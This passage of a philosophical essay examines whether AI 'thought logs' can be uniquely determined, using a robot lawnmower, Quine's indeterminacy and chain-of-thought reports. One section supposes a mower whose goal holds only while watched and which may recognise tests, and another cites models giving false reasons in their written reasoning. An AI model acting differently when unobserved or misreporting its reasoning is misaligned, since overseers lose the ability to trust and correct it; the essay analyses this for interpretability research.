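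Tsvetkov's second doubt is about matching states of the network to attitudes. Researchers have found a direction in some language models that makes them refuse requests, and one could log it as a desire not to help. But later studies found several such directions. Some may correspond to a desire to follow company policy and others to a desire to act as a responsible assistant. Superposition makes the matching harder, because a single pattern of activations may partly match both the belief that Alice admires Bob and a desire to visit Peru.

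The third problem is that the log could be infinitely long. A system that believes *p* is arguably also disposed to accept "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, such as "Moving the queen to f8 will win or the moon is made of cheese". Chalmers raised this problem and suggested logging only the attitudes that are active at the time. Tsvetkov objects that this would leave out too much, because a stereotype stored in a network's weights can influence its answers without appearing as an active thought.

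She thinks a more promising answer is that networks may not hold all these beliefs. In one study, a network gave correct driving directions around Manhattan, but the street map researchers reconstructed from its directions included intersections that don't exist. The network might not believe everything its directions imply. Similarly, a network could store *p* and work out "*p* or *q*" only when asked, and a good log would then record only *p*.

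Tsvetkov's first two doubts are mainly about vehicles, the internal states that carry content. So is the problem that different sparse autoencoders find different features in the same model. Better methods might resolve all three problems. Quine's question about reference would remain even if researchers found exactly one state for each belief.

### Two logs for one lawnmower

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, applies that question to thought logging. It argues that incompatible sets of attitudes might satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If so, there would be no unique log to recover, and a thought logger's output would depend partly on its builders' choices.

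How much this matters depends on how the logs differ. Suppose a robot lawnmower has to avoid animals, and a thought logger produces the log in the middle column below. A follower of Quine proposes the log in the right column.

| Type of entry | Log about cats | Log about undetached cat parts |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, credence 0.9 | There is a cat in the long grass. | There is an undetached cat part whose cat is in the long grass. |
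| Judgement, credence 0.8 | If I mow now, I will hurt a cat. | If I mow now, I will hurt the cat that some undetached cat part belongs to. |
| Goal | There are no cats in the long grass. | There are no undetached cat parts whose cat is in the long grass. |
| Goal | I hurt no cats. | I hurt no cat that an undetached cat part belongs to. |
| Action | I stop the blades. | I stop the blades. |

Each entry on the right is true in exactly the same situations as the one beside it. Both logs therefore lead us to expect that the mower will wait while the cat sleeps, also wait if it can see only a tail, and start again when the cat walks away.

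The mower's plans are the same too. A standard way to choose between actions is to multiply the value *U* of each possible outcome *s* by its probability, given the action *a*, and add up the results:

*EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) U(s)*

Suppose mowing now has a value of 5, mowing later has a value of 4 and hurting a cat has a value of −100. Mowing now has an expected value of 5 − 0.8 × 100, or −75, and waiting is worth 4, so the mower waits. In the rival log, the outcome with probability 0.8 has a longer description but the same probability and value, so mowing now still has an expected value of −75 and the mower still waits.

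In both logs, the mower could perhaps achieve its goal for the grass by cutting a cat to pieces, which would leave no undetached cat parts there and no cat either. A safety inspector might still prefer the first log, because the mention of undetached parts in the second makes this horrible solution easier to notice. But in both logs, only the goal of not hurting cats rules it out, so a careful inspector would ask the same questions about how strong that goal is.

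These may not even be two different logs. Chalmers mentions two views of what propositions are. On one, they are made up of concepts, so a proposition about cats differs from one about undetached cat parts. On the other, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true, so the two logs contain the same propositions in different words. The second view is enough for predicting what the mower will do. Someone who holds the first view can still ask which concepts the mower has, and the answer differs between the logs.

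Byrne suggests that if the facts leave open whether a subject has a belief, an interpreter should say that it is indeterminate whether the subject has it, and should say the same of any physically identical subject. A thought logger could do the same by recording only what the best logs have in common. For the mower, that would include the situations in which each entry is true, the credences and the actions.

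### A goal for when nobody is watching

Other rival logs would matter a lot. Suppose the mower's goal is "I hurt no cats while someone is watching" instead of "I hurt no cats". Engineers watched every test, so both goals fit everything the mower has done.

But the goals would lead to different actions when a cat is asleep in an empty garden, so they are not rivals in Quine's sense. Quine's linguist was interested in everything speakers were disposed to say, including their answers to questions nobody had asked. Likewise, there is a fact about what the mower would do in the empty garden, whether or not anyone has tested it. Any two logs that include the same beliefs are also not rivals if their goals would lead to different actions in some situation. Finding out what the mower would do may be difficult. The engineers can hide a camera and use a dummy cat, but if the mower can recognise a test,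 they may have to look for the feature that responds to being watched and turn it down.

An interpreter could try to hide the difference by changing the beliefs along with the goals. For example, the interpreter could say that the mower wants to hurt cats and stops its blades because it believes that stopping them hurts cats. This fits the use principle, since the mower acts in a way that would achieve its goal if its beliefs were true. If this interpretation were right, the mower would become dangerous as soon as someone corrected its belief.

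However, a belief should respond to evidence. Engineers could repeatedly show the mower that stopping its blades leaves cats unharmed. If the sinister log is correct, the mower should eventually no longer stop its blades for cats. Engineers could also check whether the state that the interpreter labels "the cat gets hurt" is active during films of injured cats or films of sleeping ones. The interpreter could explain away each result by changing another label, but if that state always responds to unhurt cats and the mower always acts to keep them unhurt, the claim that it wants to hurt them seems to mean little.

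Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give similar examples for beliefs. A probe that seems to show which statements a model treats as true may instead be detecting which statements experts widely believe. Testing the probe on a true statement that most experts reject would distinguish the two. A model might also accept a statement as good enough to act on without believing it. Friedman and Duede point out that acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief depends on the evidence, so researchers should vary the stakes and the evidence separately. They think probes are too crude for this and recommend testing behaviour in many settings.

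### Zero degrees and thirty-two degrees

To explain why the choice between rival interpretations was harmless, Davidson compared it to measuring temperature. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about how cold it is. The two scales are different ways of stating the same fact, and a rule takes us from one to the other:

*F = 1.8C + 32*

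Chalmers gave another example that applies to logs. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 show how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well, because the gaps between the options are still equal. He also doubts there is an absolute scale for desires. We could multiply all the mower's values by ten, so that mowing now scores −750 and waiting scores 40, and the log would be just as correct.

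*A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) defends Davidson's comparison with temperature scales. There can be a fact about the temperature even if there is no fact about which scale is the right one. Similarly, two different descriptions of what a speaker can do with a language may both be correct, without any doubt that she can do it.

The comparison is convincing for the mower's two logs but harder to apply to words. "0 degrees Celsius" and "32 degrees Fahrenheit" refer to the same temperature, whereas a rabbit and its ear are different things. Davidson can reply that we should compare whole sentences, and that "There is a rabbit" is true in the same situations as "There is an undetached rabbit part". A word's reference is then like the number on the thermometer, which depends on the scale. Davidson treated reference as a theoretical construct that helps us state when sentences are true.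 But on this view there is no further fact about whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts, so Davidson has accepted Quine's conclusion and explained why it need not worry us.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses temperature to illustrate what Quine required of a real fact. The average energy of the molecules fixes the temperature, whichever scale we use. For the comparison to hold, a log also needs a counterpart to that energy, which might be the mower's dispositions and the situations in which its internal states occur.

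Davidson thought there were many more alternatives than these, because he assumed that any theory produced by reshuffling what words refer to, as in the proof about the three cats, would also fit all the evidence. Jackman questions this assumption in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*. A theory of what someone's sentences mean is part of a larger theory of her behaviour, so a reshuffled theory has to fit into that larger theory too. If we logged the mower as stopping for a cherry, we would also have to explain why it stops when a cat is in front of its camera. This counts against distant alternatives like cherries, but not against undetached cat parts, which are in front of the camera whenever a cat is.

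The conference abstract suggests two ways to avoid the problem of several logs. One is to reject the idea that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation says they are. The other is to find stricter constraints, perhaps based on ideal rationality. *Measuring the Mental*, a defence of Davidson's comparison, gives a reason to doubt the second option, because it concludes that indeterminacy in meaning comes largely from indeterminacy in what counts as rational. In any case, stricter standards of rationality would not favour either of the mower's logs, because waiting is equally rational on both.

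### Whose English is the log in?

In the late 1960s, Quine proposed that questions about reference make sense only relative to a background language. He compared this to position, which we can give only relative to a system of coordinates. We can ask what "gavagai" refers to once we have chosen a way of translating it into English, and on the usual translation it refers to rabbits. To say what "rabbit" refers to, we need another language, and the same question arises about that one. In practice, Quine said, we stop at our own language and take its words at face value.

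Entries in a thought log are already relative to a way of translating. Lewis suggested that each entry should identify Karl's belief by a sentence in our language or in Karl's, and a log for engineers would have to use the engineers' language. "There is a cat in the long grass" is then a good entry relative to the ordinary way of translating the mower's states into English, and the rival entry is equally good relative to another way.

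Davidson objected to this answer because choosing a language settles how we answer questions about reference but doesn't settle reference itself. The objection is a good one, since if there is no fact about what "rabbit" refers to, pairing "gavagai" with it cannot create one. But Quine only needed to explain how we can talk sensibly about reference without such a fact, and taking our own words at face value explains that.

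In 1987 John Searle argued that there must be more to meaning than behaviour. When he uses the word "rabbit", he knows that he means rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts, so if his behaviour can't distinguish the two, something else must. He added that we could not understand Quine's example unless we already grasped the difference between the two translations. Quine and Davidson would reply that we have to study even what we ourselves mean from the position of other people trying to understand us.

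If Searle is right about people, an engineer who reads "There is a cat in the long grass" knows exactly what the sentence means, because it is in her own language. But she also understands the rival sentence, and understanding both does not tell her which better describes the mower's state. To apply Searle's argument to the mower, she would have to assume that the mower knows what it means in the way she knows what she means. Searle would have rejected that assumption, since he had argued earlier in the 1980s that running a program is not enough for understanding.

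*Concept Alignment* argues instead that people and AI systems need concepts with the same structure to understand each other. For example, young children often think a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one when both hold the same amount. A child and an adult may both say "more", but they will disagree about how to share the juice because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. The paper's practical aim is for people to communicate with AI systems as well as they do with one another.

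That is a sensible aim, and tests for it would reveal many misunderstandings. A mower that confused a cat's size with its distance would reason differently from its owner, just as the child does. But the rival can give the mower's concepts and its owner's the same reading, as he did with the English and French models, and the two still understand each other. So shared structure can be a good test of whether two systems are likely to misunderstand each other, even though it does not answer Quine's argument.

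### Asking the model

Researchers could ask a language model what it believes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought looks a lot like a thought log. Chalmers calls it "pre-interpreted" because it is already in English sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities.

The main problem with using a chain of thought as a log is that it may be inaccurate. Chalmers cites experiments in which models gave false reasons for their answers, and he expects that chains of thought also leave out important beliefs and goals. For example, a model's answer may depend on a hint in the question that its written reasoning never mentions. Researchers can detect this by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changes.

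Other methods put activations directly into words. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, amplified one of a model's features and asked the model what was in a blank picture. Researchers can also train a second language model to take the first model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They train it on activations from known sources, such as a story about a cat, and reward it for correct answers.

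These readings can be better evidence than ordinary self-reports because they depend on activations that researchers choose. If a researcher replaces the activations for a cat with those for a dog and the answer changes to "a dog", the answer was not just a guess from the conversation. It can still be wrong in ordinary ways. The second model might fill in likely details, as when the labels from photographs included a bird for a feature for branches, or describe information that the first model carries but never uses.

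Suppose a method has passed every such test, and its output for the mower's camera network is "There is a cat in the long grass." The output is in English, so the rival can translate "cat" as he translated the speakers' "gavagai", taking it to refer to undetached cat parts. The second model's training doesn't rule this out, because it would have been the same if the people who wrote the questions had meant undetached cat parts.

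A researcher could ask the model more directly, "Does this state stand for cats or for undetached cat parts?" A model that has learned English will probably answer "cats", as English speakers do. But the perverse translator takes the English word "cats" to refer to undetached cat parts, so he will read this answer as confirming his view. If the model instead answered "undetached cat parts", it may be repeating philosophy articles about Quine, so it would be better to check its training data for them than to rewrite the log.
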